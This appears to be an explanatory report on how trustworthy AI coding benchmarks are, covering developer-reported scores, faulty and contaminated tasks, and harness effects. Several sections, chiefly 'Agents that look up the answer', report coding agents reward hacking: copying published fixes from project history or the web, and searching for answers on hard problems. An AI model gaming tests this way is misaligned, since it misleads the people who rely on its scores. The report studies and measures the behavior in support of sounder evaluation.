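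Google reported that Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 89.4% to 90.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but the testing company Vals AI measured 81.3%, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs. IntuitionLabs doesn't explain the difference, which is at least 8 points and could easily change which product someone buys.

Outside tests can also confirm a developer's results. Using Claude Code, Anthropic measured 52.3% for Opus 5 and 42.0% for Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The public leaderboard's scores, also from runs with Claude Code, were 51.8% and 44.5%. Similar set-ups gave similar scores, so the larger disagreements elsewhere are more likely to come from differences in set-up than from dishonesty.

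### Benchmarks that only the developer can see

When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported that the model scored 73.1% on its internal benchmark, Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that the announcement gave no results for other companies' models and didn't describe how OpenAI had composed or vetted the benchmark.

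An outsider can't tell whether Expert-SWE's tasks resemble ordinary work, whether its tests reject correct solutions, or whether OpenAI had trained the model on similar problems. The size of the improvement is also hard to judge, because a gain of 4.6 points would be about five tasks in a set of 100, which could be luck, but 46 in a set of 1,000. OpenAI's audits of public benchmarks found many faulty tasks, and nobody outside the company can audit Expert-SWE.

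Other companies do this too. Ganhotra notes, for example, that Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4.7 only with its own previous model on an internal coding test, and that the code editor company Cursor used CursorBench to promote its Composer 2.5 model. He wants every published score, including those from private benchmarks, to come with an audit trail that covers faulty tasks, hidden requirements and checks for leaked solutions.

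Keeping a benchmark private is useful because other developers can't accidentally train on tasks that never appear online. Private results don't always favor the company's own model. On Meta's internal test of instruction following, Muse Spark 1.3 scored 57.8, behind both Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But such tests are probably most useful to the company that runs them, because it can look at the tasks when a score changes.

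### What developers do better

A developer usually knows how to get the best out of its own model. Willison's *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2* quotes Meta as saying it trained Muse Spark 1.2 alongside its coding agent, Muse Code, so that they would work best together. An outsider who runs the model in a generic harness may underestimate how well it performs in Muse Code. But a developer can also underestimate its rivals' models. According to Tenten, Meta warned that its settings for other companies' models were its best effort but not necessarily ideal.

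Developers can also make more attempts at each task. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 on each Terminal-Bench 4.0 task 15 times, for 990 attempts in all. The public leaderboard's figures for earlier Claude models come from five attempts per task.

Developers also publish unwelcome results. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 on FrontierCode and worse than Opus 5 on Toolathlon. OpenAI's page for Astra includes Artificial Analysis's general index, where Astra scores 61.2 and Fable 5.1 scores 65.7. Such admissions make outright fabrication unlikely, but developers still decide which tests to run, which settings to use and which results to put at the top of the page.

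### How independent are the outsiders?

A tester can be independent in some ways but not others. It may have no product to sell but rely on a developer for early access, or it may fund its own testing but run a test that someone else designed. The last column below is a rough judgement based on the other columns.

| Tester | Funding and commercial stake | Early access | Control of tests and publication | Independence |
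|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Non-profit, no coding agent to sell | For some models | Designs its own tests and publishes its own results | High |
| Epoch AI | Research organisation, no coding agent to sell | Varies | Runs some tests and republishes others | High for its own runs |
| Artificial Analysis | Company, no coding agent to sell | For some models | Runs and publishes its own indexes | Fairly high |
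| Academic groups | Little to gain from any one model's success | Little sign of it | Publish their own leaderboards | High |
| Individual reviewers | Varies, often a blog or newsletter | Sometimes a few days | Choose their own tasks | Varies |
| Cognition | Sells an agent and develops a model | For some models | Runs its own benchmark | Low for its own model |

Epoch AI acknowledged in January 2025 that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of its problems. This arrangement doesn't affect Epoch's coding results, but readers needed to know about it to judge OpenAI's FrontierMath scores.

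Early access lets testers publish while people are choosing a model, but it also gives developers some influence, because they can decide whom to invite next time. METR examined Mythos 5.1 before its release, and Anthropic summarised the findings in its own launch document. The same document included Artificial Analysis's results for Fable 5.1, so Artificial Analysis had evidently received the model early. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*, mentions a few days of preview access. None of this shows that the testers softened their conclusions. When testers publish under their own names, readers can at least check the developer's summary.

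When two websites show the same score, both may be reporting a single measurement. For example, Epoch AI publishes DeepSWE results taken from Datacurve's leaderboard, which runs every model through mini-SWE-agent four times per task. Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, an academic leaderboard, lists the harness and the model in separate columns, which makes set-ups easier to compare.

An independent test can still be imprecise if it is small. Ruby on Rails (2026), an open-source project for building websites, tested 17 models on its own tasks and scored both Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 at 92%. It also found a failure that a general benchmark might have missed. Fable 5 failed all three attempts at a task worded like a security report, apparently because it wrongly treated the job as a security problem. Fable 5.1 fixed every finding in the same task. But the project ran each task only three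 times and warns that its results rest on relatively few runs.

Cognition is the hardest to classify. It sells the coding agent Devin, runs FrontierCode and lists its own model, SWE-2, on the leaderboard. It is also OpenAI's business partner. It added Astra to Devin on launch day, and OpenAI's launch page quotes a Cognition executive praising the model.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives some reasons to trust the benchmark anyway. More than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. The new version also lowered the standing of Cognition's own model, SWE-2, which fell from third of the eight models compared on version 1.1, with 50.0%, to sixth on version 2.0, with 23.9%.

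That fall is weak evidence that Cognition tuned SWE-2 to the older tasks, intentionally or not, because Kimi K3, from an unrelated company, lost slightly more points. Still, Cognition chooses the tasks and the grading rules, so its results are more convincing for other companies' models than for SWE-2. An outside test of SWE-2 would be more useful than another score from Cognition.

Outsiders can't freely run such a test on some of the strongest models. Mythos 5.1 had the highest Terminal-Bench 4.0 score in Anthropic's and OpenAI's September launch documents, but Anthropic gives direct access only to vetted people and organisations. Its predecessor, Mythos 5, had no independent evaluations when DeepLearning.AI published *Behold Mythos!*. Artificial Analysis had tested Fable 5 instead, with Claude Opus 4.8 taking over when the safeguards blocked a request. That was a fair test of what most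 customers could use, but it couldn't confirm Anthropic's scores for Mythos 5.

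## How do coding benchmarks stop telling models apart?

Even with full access to every model, a tester can rank two agents only on tasks that one solves and the other fails. A benchmark with hundreds of tasks can therefore rank the leading agents on just a few dozen, and some of those may be broken, included in one model's training data, or easy to pass by copying.

A benchmark can have all four of the following problems at once.

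| Problem | What goes wrong | Effect on a ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | The leading models score close to the ceiling | The leaders nearly tie, and luck or small faults determine their order |
| Faulty tasks | The tests reject correct solutions or accept wrong ones | Models gain or lose points for reasons other than the quality of their code |
| Contamination | A model's training data included the tasks or their solutions | A model that remembers more answers moves up |
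| Reward hacking | An agent gets a pass by a shortcut instead of doing the task | An agent that looks for shortcuts more often moves up |

### When almost every model passes

SvelteBench tests whether models can write components for Svelte 5, which introduced new syntax to the Svelte website framework. According to Svelte Themes' *svelte-bench*, it follows HumanEval's method of sending the model a prompt and running prewritten tests on the code the model returns. Khromov (2025), in *This AI model writes Svelte 5 code PERFECTLY*, explained that he built the benchmark because most models struggled with the new syntax, which was rare in their training data.

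About thirty models now reportedly score 100%. A developer can conclude that any of them will probably do for small Svelte components, but can't use the benchmark to choose among them. A much better model would also score 100%.

Saturation can also appear as a very wide margin of error. METR's interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end is close to the estimate for the previous model, Opus 4.5, and the high end is more than a week and a half of full-time work.

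METR needs many failures on long tasks to locate the point where its fitted curve falls to 50%. Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software engineering tasks in the set that would take a person more than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few long tasks left to fail, a few lucky or unlucky attempts could move the estimate by many hours.

The task lengths were also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of 8 hours or more. METR (2026) later found that other reasonable ways of fitting the curve lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%. More attempts at the same tasks would not have fixed either problem. METR needed longer tasks, which it added in November.

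### SWE-bench Verified: bad tests and remembered fixes

SWE-bench Verified was harder to diagnose because its scores stalled well below 100%. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark.

OpenAI picked 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

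The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the 138 tasks, was tests that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one task, a user of the Python tool pylint wants its diagrams to show variable types. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the request, so an agent can add the feature correctly and still fail because it chose a different name.

Another 18.8% had tests for behaviour that the description left out. One SymPy task came from a change that fixed three bugs in the same function. The description covers only one, but the tests cover all three.

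The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 struggled with, not to the whole benchmark. But those 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. An agent that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%, less than 3 points above the record at the time. Better programming could therefore add little to the top score, though agents could still raise it by guessing or remembering hidden requirements.

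OpenAI found signs that GPT-5.2 was solving some tasks from memory. The model had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't explicitly request. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the parameter's name and a guess that Django had introduced it around version 4.1 or 4.2; the correct version was 4.1. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark, slightly more than the top score had risen in the previous six months. GPT-5.2 may have solved some of them without remembering anything, however.

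OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, for up to 15 turns each. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description. Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from the code verbatim. Gemini produced details of one fix after GPT-5 gave it little more than the task's ID.

This is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks in training. It is weaker evidence that this affected their scores, because persistent questioning may draw out memorized material that never appears in ordinary work. OpenAI also didn't say how many tasks each model remembered, so nobody can correct the scores and rank the models accurately.

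Some tests had the opposite fault and accepted wrong answers. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined 49 Verified tasks and found that an incorrect patch could pass the tests in about 28.5% of them. Across 134 submissions, pass rates were 14 percentage points higher on these tasks than on sound tasks that people had rated as similarly difficult. Lenient tests probably account for some of the gap, though these tasks may also have been easier in ways the ratings missed.

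OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination in its questioning.

### SWE-bench Pro lasted five months

Scale AI, a data company, created SWE-bench Pro. Its 731 public tasks span several programming languages, and many require changes to several files. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, chose the benchmark for a public dashboard of AI progress, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

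OpenAI published its second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, in July 2026. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents built on Codex investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

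Many of the faults resembled those in Verified. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives the example of a task whose description specified one space but whose hidden test required two.

These figures imply that the top score was partly undeserved. A score of 80.3% means about 587 solved tasks, but the agent-assisted review flagged all but 531 tasks as broken, and the engineers flagged all but 482. The best model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the review's count, or 105 by the engineers' count.

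Tests that accept incomplete work would explain only some of these passes. The agent-assisted review found this fault in about 30 tasks, and the engineers named it as the main problem in about 69. Even if the model passed all of those, it must have passed dozens of other broken tasks. It could have guessed what the tests required, remembered the original fix, or found it during the evaluation.

### Agents that look up the answer

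Each SWE-bench Pro task comes from a change that a project has already made, so the solution is usually public. VentureBeat reported that Datacurve, which makes the rival benchmark DeepSWE, had found each project's full change history inside the test environment, including the fix. An agent could therefore copy the fix even if it wasn't in the agent's training data.

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured how often this happened. He works at Cursor, which sells the coding model Composer. An auditing agent reviewed 731 trajectories of Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort and classified 63% of the successful ones as having retrieved the fix, usually from the internet and less often from the project's history.

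Jain then removed the history, blocked most internet access and ran the tests again. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point, and OpenAI's GPT models generally fell less than Opus 4.8.

The same changes also changed the ranking on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark. Among the 18 combinations of model and effort setting that Jain lists, Opus 4.6 at maximum effort rose from 15th to 8th, while Composer 2.5 dropped from 9th to last. Composer 2.5 also fell from 8th to 16th in a comparison of coding agents run by the company Superconductor, after Superconductor closed a similar leak.

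Cursor promotes its private CursorBench as an alternative to public benchmarks, so it has an interest in showing that they are unreliable. But Cursor's own model, Composer, had the largest drop in Jain's SWE-bench Pro results, so he wasn't protecting it.

A model that copies a fix may have been able to solve the task without it. Opus 4.8 passed about 637 tasks and retrieved the fix on roughly 400 of them, yet closing the leaks reduced its passes by only about 100. It could apparently have solved about three-quarters of the copied tasks by itself. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for an unnamed leading model. That model had copied published solutions on 351 tasks that it passed, and it still passed 237 of them after the researchers blocked GitHub.

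A tester will therefore overrate a model by accepting copied fixes, or underrate it by scoring them all as failures. Rerunning the test without the leaks gives a better estimate of programming skill. But blocking the internet to stop the leaks also takes away documentation that a working developer would let the agent read.

The Coding Agent Index that Artificial Analysis launched in May 2026 included a hard subset of SWE-bench Pro. In June the company replaced that subset with DeepSWE because some models had copied solutions from a project's history, The Decoder reports. According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, the company now has an AI judge read every attempt that passes Terminal-Bench, and gives zero to any agent that obtained the answer instead of working it out. Agents may install software and read documentation.

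Such judges seem to work reasonably well. *EvilGenie* (Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that an AI judge was highly effective at spotting clear cases of reward hacking, and that extra hidden tests added little.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested frontier models on unseen problems in an environment where answers couldn't leak. Nearly every model still searched for them, some more often and more widely than others. The models concentrated their searches on the hardest problems. Gui argues that models learn this habit in training environments that do leak answers. That is plausible, but testing models after training can't establish how they learned it.

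Two other audits from November 2026 found little reward hacking. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, found attempts in 38 of 2,912 trials, or 1.3%. Only eight of the attempts earned credit, and removing that credit changed no model's rank. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a developer's check of its own model on Terminal-Bench 2.1. A judge flagged 24 of the model's 500 passing trials, all on ten tasks. Not counting these lowered the score from 70.2% to 66.9%.

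OWE-Bench grades the work with a separate, clean copy of the code, so its agents had little chance of gaining from tampering. Gui's result doesn't contradict these low rates, because a model can look for the answers to a few hard problems and still cheat in very few trials overall. How often a model cheats therefore depends on both the test and the model. A drop of 3.3 points is still larger than many of the gaps developers advertise.

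### OpenAI's stake and Scale AI's answer

OpenAI sells models that compete on these benchmarks, and one of its main products, Codex, scored poorly on SWE-bench Pro. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 31 on that part of the Coding Agent Index, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE, Codex's overall index score rose from 65 to 76. This moved it past Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73, and to within a point of Claude Code with Fable 5.

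OpenAI's February audit also began with tasks that an OpenAI model had failed, so discarding the faulty ones would probably help OpenAI's models more than others. Outsiders can't remove the faulty tasks and rescore the models because, as Ganhotra points out, OpenAI never published its verdicts on individual tasks.

There are still good reasons to believe the audits. Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro before OpenAI criticised it, and for a different reason. If GPT models copied less than their rivals, the old index may have been unfair to Codex. OpenAI's findings were also embarrassing for the company, because it had helped create Verified, had recommended Pro, and used its own GPT-5.2 as an example of contamination.

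The best check comes from Scale AI, which had reason to defend its benchmark but repaired it instead. Scale AI and the AI company Reflection AI produced SWE-Bench Pro V2, which came out in October 2026. Dan and colleagues fixed or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%).

That figure overstates the disagreement with OpenAI, because about half of the 480 tasks mainly had problems with the grading software or test environment. In another 190 tasks, or 26%, the tests required something the instructions didn't mention, contradicted the instructions or missed part of the work. These categories don't match OpenAI's exactly, but 26% is close to the 27.4% from OpenAI's agent-assisted review.

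Scale AI hired 23 engineers, who spent 404 hours on the review. They clarified instructions and discarded tasks with bad tests. After each correction, a second engineer who hadn't seen the original version had to solve the task from the new text alone. In one task, the instructions led agents to report an application as "Sample.app", while the hidden test required "Sample". No agent had solved this task, but all five systems in the comparison did after the engineers added the missing rule.

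The repairs showed that the benchmark was nearly saturated. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the 642 remaining tasks and Fable 5.1 scored 99.1%, a difference of two tasks. Kimi K3 scored 97.5%, just above GPT-6 Astra at 96.9%. On the much harder FrontierCode 2.0, Astra scored 42.8% and Kimi K3 only 17.7%.

Dan and colleagues warn that small differences among the leaders on V2 don't reflect ability. They recommend using it to compare cheaper models, measure costs, and notice when an updated product starts failing tasks that every recent system solves. Scores on their subset of 51 hard tasks range from 52.9% to 98.0%, but even this subset can't separate the top four systems. The original fixes are older than the models, so some of the 99.4% could still come from memory.

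### Making the tasks harder

In October 2026, scores on FrontierCode 1.1 were far below the maximum but close together. Cognition then released version 2.0. The table shows the six models in Cognition's comparison that had scored highest on version 1.1.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
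| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |

The range of scores grew from 7.6 points to 21.6, and Cognition's own SWE-2 fell from third to last. The new reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average, and an agent must meet 43% more requirements to score any points.

The new version mainly widened the gap between the top two models and the rest. Opus 5.5's lead over Astra grew only from 1.3 to 2.7 points, so someone choosing between those two learned little from the new version.

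Stricter grading can also magnify minor differences, so a wider range of scores isn't necessarily more accurate. The range is more credible here because ExpertCrowd-SWE, which has different tasks and authors, also put Opus 5.5 slightly ahead of Astra and both far ahead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

A task can also fail to separate models because it is too hard. Vrdoljak and colleagues included one on which all seven models scored between 2.3% and 2.7%, so for now it is as useless for ranking them as a task they all solve. Most of the tasks fall between these extremes. Of 699 pairings of a model with a task, only 26 earned full credit on every attempt and 14 earned zero on every attempt.

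### Fresh, hidden or expert-written tasks

The most direct way to avoid contamination is to use new tasks, since a model can't have trained on a problem that didn't exist when its training ended. Ganhotra cites LiveCodeBench, which sorts programming problems by date for this reason. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) describes a newer source of tasks, recorded sessions of developers working with coding agents.

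Those sessions rarely come with usable tests, so the researchers' system writes its own. It then checks them against deliberately broken code and a solver that works without seeing the tests. Because the tests are new, they may still contain faults that nobody has found. The tasks are new too, but that advantage lasts only until they enter the next models' training data. Each new set of tasks also needs some link to the old one before anyone can compare their scores.

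Tasks stay useful longer when they are kept private. About 85% of METR's tasks are private, so METR can also check for contamination by recalculating a model's horizon without the public tasks. This made little difference for most models, but Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%. METR traced the drop to high scores on a set of research engineering tasks and thought those scores were legitimate. A gap between scores on public and private tasks is therefore a reason to read the trajectories, but it doesn't prove contamination by itself.

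Private tasks don't stay entirely private either, because testers have to send them to the company that runs the model. For open models, METR looks for a host that doesn't store data.

In July, OpenAI called for benchmarks that experienced developers build specifically for testing models. FrontierCode fits that description, but each of the 132 tasks in version 2.0 took more than 40 hours to build, or over 5,000 hours in total. Artificial Analysis had used version 1.1 for only about a month before moving to 2.0.

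*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) found that even expert-written tasks often contain unstated assumptions and fragile grading that human reviewers can't reliably catch. Cognition's own checks frequently turned up overlooked cases in solutions that open-source projects had already accepted. In 80% of Cognition's tasks, the reference solution now differs from the project's. This should also make copying the public fix less useful, since it may no longer earn full credit.

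Ganhotra's rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail", would work with any of these remedies. The trail should list faults, hidden requirements and leak checks, and explain how people reviewed the tasks and how much uncertainty remains. If part of a benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the publisher should also report a score for that part alone.

The second score would probably help readers most. With a list of the 82 faulty Verified tasks, anyone could have removed them and recalculated the ranking in minutes. Developers now mostly disclose such concerns in footnotes. On its launch page for GPT-5.5, OpenAI noted evidence of memorisation on SWE-bench Pro. On its page for Opus 4.7, Anthropic said that its checks had flagged some problems on three versions of SWE-bench, but neither company told buyers how many points to subtract.

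But publishing an audit trail can damage the benchmark. A public list of the function names that hidden tests expect would give answers to the next generation of models. Publishing the tasks has the same drawback. Terminal-Bench's tasks and solutions are online, so Artificial Analysis has to check passing attempts for copied answers.

Keeping a benchmark's tasks secret also prevents outsiders from finding faults in them. Users reported the leaked history in SWE-bench Pro on the benchmark's public GitHub page. Cognition has not released FrontierCode's tasks, so readers have to trust the company. Artificial Analysis now checks Cognition's scores by running the same 132 tasks itself, but it uses Cognition's tests and grading criteria, so it would repeat any mistakes in them.

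A reasonable compromise is for benchmark makers to keep current tasks private, publish the grading rules and the number of faults found, and let an auditor with no model to sell inspect the full set. They could then release everything when they retire a version. Buyers would still have to rely on the auditor while the results mattered most, since the ranked models might be out of date by the time the tasks became public.

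## How much of a result comes from the model and how much from the harness?

Even when a benchmark's tasks are sound, its scores measure a model and a harness together. Across the wide range of agents on public leaderboards, most of the difference in scores comes from the model. When testers change only the harness, the pass rate usually changes by a few points, and the cost often changes much more. Some pairings are exceptions, though, and many leading agents are only a few points apart.

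### What a harness can change

A model can use its harness's tools only if it calls them in the right format. *Harness Tax for GUI Agents* (2026) gives an extreme example from computer use. Switching to a stricter tool-call format, with nothing else changed, lowered Qwen3.8 Flash Next's average score on 55 selected tasks from 81.6 to 28.9. In one task, the model had to add a sound file to a presentation. The stricter format required a plain number for each coordinate of a mouse click, but the model wrote each number as a list, so it failed before it could start on the task itself.

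Extra tools can also make a model perform worse. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gives agents a chain of requests about one project. Its main harness is mini-swe-agent, whose only tool is a command line. GPT-5.6 did as well there as in the better-equipped OpenHands SDK, but GLM-5.3-Flash scored 29 points lower in Codex than in mini-swe-agent. GLM-5.3-Flash also broke working code more often in all three richer harnesses.

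Context management matters most when the context window is small. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two versions of one harness on 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with a window of 20,480 tokens. The standard version gave the model the whole conversation. The modified version shortened old tool results as the window filled, and intervened when the model repeated itself or stalled. These changes raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72. Today's leading models have far larger windows, so they would probably gain less on tasks of this size.

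A harness can also give the model more chances to solve a task. Some harnesses run tests after an edit and send the errors back to the model, while others produce several patches and choose one. Rombaut found that 11 of the 13 open-source harnesses combine more than one such strategy. If a model solves a task 60% of the time, two independent attempts include at least one solution 84% of the time. The harness reaches 84% only if it always picks a correct attempt when there is one.

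Minor rules in a harness can have a large effect on results. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran Qwen3.8-27B in three harnesses and found that its pass rate was 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in Claude Code or mini-SWE-agent. They suspect that the limit on the length of a single reply caused the gap. When a reply hits the limit, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode doesn't. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended when a reply hit the limit, and 33 of them failed. Raising the limit recovered some of the lost tasks, but that gain could have been luck.

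Stopping rules can end an attempt that was going well. mini-SWE-agent doesn't compact the conversation, so an attempt stops when the context window overflows. With Qwen3.8-27B, this happened in 11 of 45 attempts at hard tasks. Most of those attempts were at tasks that the model also failed in the other two harnesses, so the overflow probably prevented few solutions.

Prompt caching can lower the cost of a run without changing the code the agent writes. Because each step resends the whole conversation, the company that hosts the model can store the part it has already processed and charge less for it. The discount applies only if the start of the prompt stays the same, so a harness that rewrites earlier messages may lose it.

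*System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) found that the instructions and tool definitions a harness sends at each step total about 12,800 tokens in Claude Code, 11,400 in Codex and 240 in a bare harness with one tool. Over 100 steps, Claude Code would send 1.28 million tokens of this material. That would cost about $6.40 at Claude Opus 5's list prices without caching, or $0.64 if all of it came from the cache.

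A caching failure can outweigh every other difference in cost. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. With the same model on the same hosting service, they estimated that a run cost $0.08 in the pi harness and $1.86 in Claude Code. Most of the gap came from differences in how much of the prompt the service read from its cache. They used an open-weight model, so the gap doesn't show what Claude Code costs with a Claude model.

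### Splitting ability into model, harness and pair

Bulut treats a leaderboard like an exam, with agents as the candidates and tasks as the questions. The method, called item response theory, uses the full table of passes and failures to estimate how able each agent is and how hard each task is. Bulut then divides an agent's ability into three parts:

log(P / (1 − P)) = μ + γ + δ − b

P is the chance that the agent solves the task. The left side is the log-odds of success, which is zero when the chance is 50%. On the right, μ is the effect of the model, γ the effect of the harness, δ the effect of that pairing, and b the difficulty of the task. A positive δ means the model and harness do better together than their results in other pairings would predict.

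Suppose a model has an effect of 1.0, its harness 0.3 and the pair −0.2, and the task has a difficulty of 0.4. Adding the three effects and subtracting the difficulty gives log-odds of 0.7, or a 67% chance of success. In another harness, with an effect of −0.3 and no pair effect, the same model would have a 57% chance on the same task.

Bulut fitted this formula to the 166 public SWE-bench Verified runs. In the raw results, 53% of the variance in ability came from the model, 38% from the harness and 9% from the pairing of the two. That split is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one harness, and 39 of the 65 harnesses ran only one model.

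If a model and a harness are tested only with each other, the results show their combined effect but not how much each contributes. A combined effect of 2 could come from a strong model in an average harness, an average model in a strong harness, or anything in between. The fitting method still divides the effect between the two, but that division comes mostly from the method's built-in assumptions.

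Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on the 35 runs in which every model had at least two harnesses and every harness had at least two models. Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 143 runs and 62,682 attempts, provided a better check because 29 of its 55 models appear in more than one harness. The ranges in brackets show the uncertainty where Bulut reports it.

| Data | Model | Harness | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
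| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 crossed runs | 81% (54–93%) | 14% (2–39%) | 5% (2–14%) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 runs | 88% (82–93%) | 8% (4–14%) | 4% (2–6%) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, 98 crossed runs | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The ranges from the 35 crossed runs are wide because the runs include only ten models and ten harnesses. The Terminal-Bench result is more precise and supports the same conclusion.

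The pair effect should be interpreted cautiously because, as well as real compatibility between a model and a harness, it includes luck and any differences the labels don't show, such as a newer harness version or more attempts. It can also include clerical errors. One result file listed every task as failed for a Gemini 3 Pro run with a reported score of 69.6%, and another file had a similar fault. Bulut removed both because including them would have made the pair variance more than five times as large.

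### How three different answers can all be right

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, examined many of the same SWE-bench Verified runs and put more weight on the harness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks across nine harnesses, a range of 29.8 percentage points. The median range among models with at least two harnesses was 15.6 points, while the top 30 entries on the leaderboard span only 8.8.

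They also found that the best harness depends on the model. They made nine comparisons, each of two models run in the same two harnesses. In six, the advantage of one harness over the other differed significantly between the models. For example, an agent from the company EPAM beat the fixed pipeline Agentless with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but lost to it with GPT-4o.

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, concluded that a model's ability and a harness's ability add up, with no need for a pair effect. Their formula is Bulut's without δ. They used it to predict results for pairs that were not in the data it was fitted to, provided the model and the harness each appeared there in other pairs. On SWE-bench Verified, it rated a randomly chosen success as more likely than a randomly chosen failure 93.0% of the time. A formula fitted to all the results, including the ones to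 be predicted, did so 94.9% of the time. Allowing some models to be more sensitive to the harness than others did not improve the predictions.

These findings are compatible because each study measured something different. Bulut's 81% and 14% are shares of variance, which squares differences and so makes the smaller effect look even smaller. In the crossed runs, a model one standard deviation better than average raises a 50% chance of success to about 91%, while a harness one standard deviation better raises it to about 72%, a large improvement for a factor with a 14% share. The best and worst of nine harnesses will usually be several standard deviations apart, so a 30-point range within one model is not surprising.

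Some of that range also has little to do with the harness's design. EPAM submitted its agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times and solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. The agent and model names stayed the same while the score rose by 23 percentage points, probably because EPAM kept improving the product.

Ge and colleagues showed that pair effects add little to predictions, not that they don't exist. Their accuracy measure depends heavily on telling easy tasks from hard ones, and a formula can do that well while misjudging the agent. Bulut's direct test found strong evidence of a pair effect on both benchmarks. Even so, predictions that left it out missed an unseen pair's pass rate by an average of only 4 points on Terminal-Bench and 7 on SWE-bench Verified. That is accurate enough to sort strong agents from weak ones but far too rough to rank the leaders.

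The answer also depends on the models being compared. Bulut's SWE-bench data run from 2023 to 2026 and include agents that solved from 0.4% to 79.2% of the tasks, so the models account for most of the variance. If the spread among today's leading models were only a fifth as wide, while harnesses and model-harness pairs varied as much as before, the harness's share of the variance would rise from 14% to about 62%.

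*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks, among models of similar ability, the harness often matters more than the model. Whether that is true depends on how much today's harnesses differ. Leaderboard data can't settle the question because teams choose their models and harnesses together, and a team with a good harness may also have better engineers or earlier access to a new model.

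### What happens when only the harness changes

Controlled tests avoid that problem by running the same model on the same tasks in several harnesses. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Where a table cell has two numbers, the first is for Qwen 3.6 Plus and the second for MiniMax M2.5.

| | Goose | OpenCode | OpenHands SDK |
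|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 48%, 38% | 50%, 46% | 50%, 46% |
| Tokens per solved task | 28,000, 37,000 | 1.15 million, 1.55 million | 841,000, 843,000 |
| Reasoning failures | 20, 15 | 15, 16 | 3, 1 |
| Wrong solutions accepted as finished | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 6, 8 |
| Ran out of time | 3, 7 | 5, 10 | 5, 6 |
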